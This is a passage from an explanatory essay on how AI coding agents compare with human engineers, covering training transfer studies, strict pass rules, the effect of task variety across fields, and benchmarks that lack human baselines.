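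The AtCoder algorithm final partly separates the effect of training from that of feedback during the work. The judge's feedback did little to help OpenAI's system find the right idea, but its developers could have trained it beforehand on any number of similar problems with automatic scoring. Its perfect result suggests that training can produce a large lead even with little guidance from the judge. The separation is only partial because contestants can often get feedback of their own by checking a fast program against a slow but reliable one on small inputs.

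Greenblatt thinks agents' ability to check their work as they go matters more than their trainers' ability to check it. He distinguishes tasks that agents can check themselves, tasks that only their trainers can check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. In his view, performance drops much more from the first group to the second than from the second to the third. This is his impression from experience, and he gives no measurements for the three groups.

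Training can help well beyond the field it covers. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repairs and changes to real codebases, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

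The trained model also ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code instead of 416. In one task, it used the project's existing functions for a database feature, while the original model rewrote the feature, much as Opus did with the donations.

But software also scored the office tasks, by checking the final state of the files and services against a list of criteria. The result therefore shows transfer from one subject to another, not from scored work to unscored work. The model also began by imitating 3,000 successful runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, which may be where it got some of its better habits. The researchers did only one training run and did not compare it with the same amount of training on software tasks.

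*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) tested whether training on shorter coding tasks helps a model with larger ones. Kimi K2.7 Code was trained on 1,700 scored tasks. On tasks in existing codebases, it earned partial credit for each new requirement it met, but nothing if it broke any tested behaviour. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks. On SWE-Marathon, where agents spend hours building complete systems, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. The combined gain across benchmarks was too large to attribute to chance, but the gain on SWE-Marathon alone could be due to chance.

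Both studies come from Surge AI, which benefits from evidence that its training tasks work. Neither tested the kind of open-ended request the company uses in sudo L7.

Greenblatt expects judgement to improve more slowly than other abilities because he thinks it comes mainly from a model's initial training on text or from practice in the same field. The 20-point rise from Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 on sudo L7 is some evidence against slow progress, even if the choice of tasks explains part of the rise.

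### Pass rules that get stricter

Broad tests often require an agent to get everything right, so an agent with a low pass rate may still have done much of the work correctly. Mehta and colleagues found this in the original model's failures on DeepSWE, a benchmark in which agents add features to existing projects. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of the failed attempts broke none of the existing behaviour that the benchmark tested.

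Other failures are further from success. In one FrontierRefactor task, agents rewrite a command-line program in Rust, and the result is tested with 5,588 checks. The best agents passed just over 4,300 and failed more than 1,000, so their versions would not count as faithful copies under any reasonable pass rule.

A pass rule can also favour the agent. In FrontierCS 2, some runs passed because they did well enough on every required measure, even though their combined score was no higher than the human code's. Switching from an average to a set of minimum requirements can therefore raise or lower an agent's result.

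Strict grading rules lower engineers' scores as well as agents', so they explain the low scores on broad work better than they explain why the AI lead would shrink. The lead shrinks only if agents miss more requirements than engineers do, or if the agents' misses are spread over more tasks.

### Why variety can favour the AI

Adding more fields or languages to a test may increase the AI lead, because no programmer is an expert in all of them. Suppose an engineer beats an agent 80% of the time in the engineer's own field and 20% of the time in any other. If the test is split evenly between the engineer's field and one other, they tie at 50%. With 13 fields, as in FrontierCS 2, the engineer wins only about 25% of the time. A team with one such specialist for each field would still win 80% of the time.

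The agent has little of this advantage in FrontierCS 2, because specialists in each field wrote the published code it has to beat. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as that code. One of those specialists, working alone on all 48 tasks with five hours for each, would probably do much worse than the published code on tasks outside their own field.

AI's lead over any one programmer could grow when work spans many languages, even if the AI does worse in some of them. When agents wrote chess engines in 17 languages, the engines in unusual languages were much weaker. But few programmers know both LaTeX and Brainfuck well enough to write a chess engine in each.

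Variety helps the AI most when one person would otherwise have to work in many unfamiliar fields. It matters less in many real jobs. A programmer who maintains a payment system for ten years doesn't need to know robotics, and an employer can hire a specialist when needed.

### Broad tests without human results

The AI lead may appear to shrink partly because of how researchers measure it. In contests, AI systems beat people who attempted the same problems. In tests of open-ended work, researchers usually report only how often the agents passed. Side by side, these results make it look as though AI went from winning to failing, but a pass rate alone doesn't show whether the agents did better or worse than people.

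A 50% pass rate marks the point where AI overtakes humans only if passing means beating a specific human standard, as it does in FrontierCS 2. In sudo L7, passing means meeting a list of criteria. Claude Fable 5.2's 52.2% could be a clear lead, if staff engineers would pass 35% of the same tasks, or a clear deficit, if they would pass 80%.

Benchmarks can also understate what agents can do. Kapoor and colleagues note that an agent may fail because of a CAPTCHA or a rate limit, neither of which has much to do with programming skill. When announcing MirrorCode, Epoch AI said that many software benchmarks cap spending on the model at around $1 to $10 per task. An engineer might spend weeks on a comparable task, so such a small budget would make the comparison a poor one.

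CRUX avoids some of these problems by using a few realistic tasks, larger budgets and detailed reviews, and it lets people help with incidental obstacles. But one or two tasks can't establish a success rate, and the method doesn't provide a human baseline by itself. The researchers whose questions the agents worked on had spent months on their papers. A good researcher with only six days might also have produced a paper that the reviewers rejected.

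The missing human baselines also affect results that favour the agents, such as their estimated speed advantage in MirrorCode. Comparing large specified programs with small open requests therefore gives better evidence of where agents struggle than of where they fall behind people.

Some results, such as a second donation system or an invented phone number, are mistakes regardless of what an average engineer would have done. But they don't show how often engineers would make serious mistakes on the same jobs.
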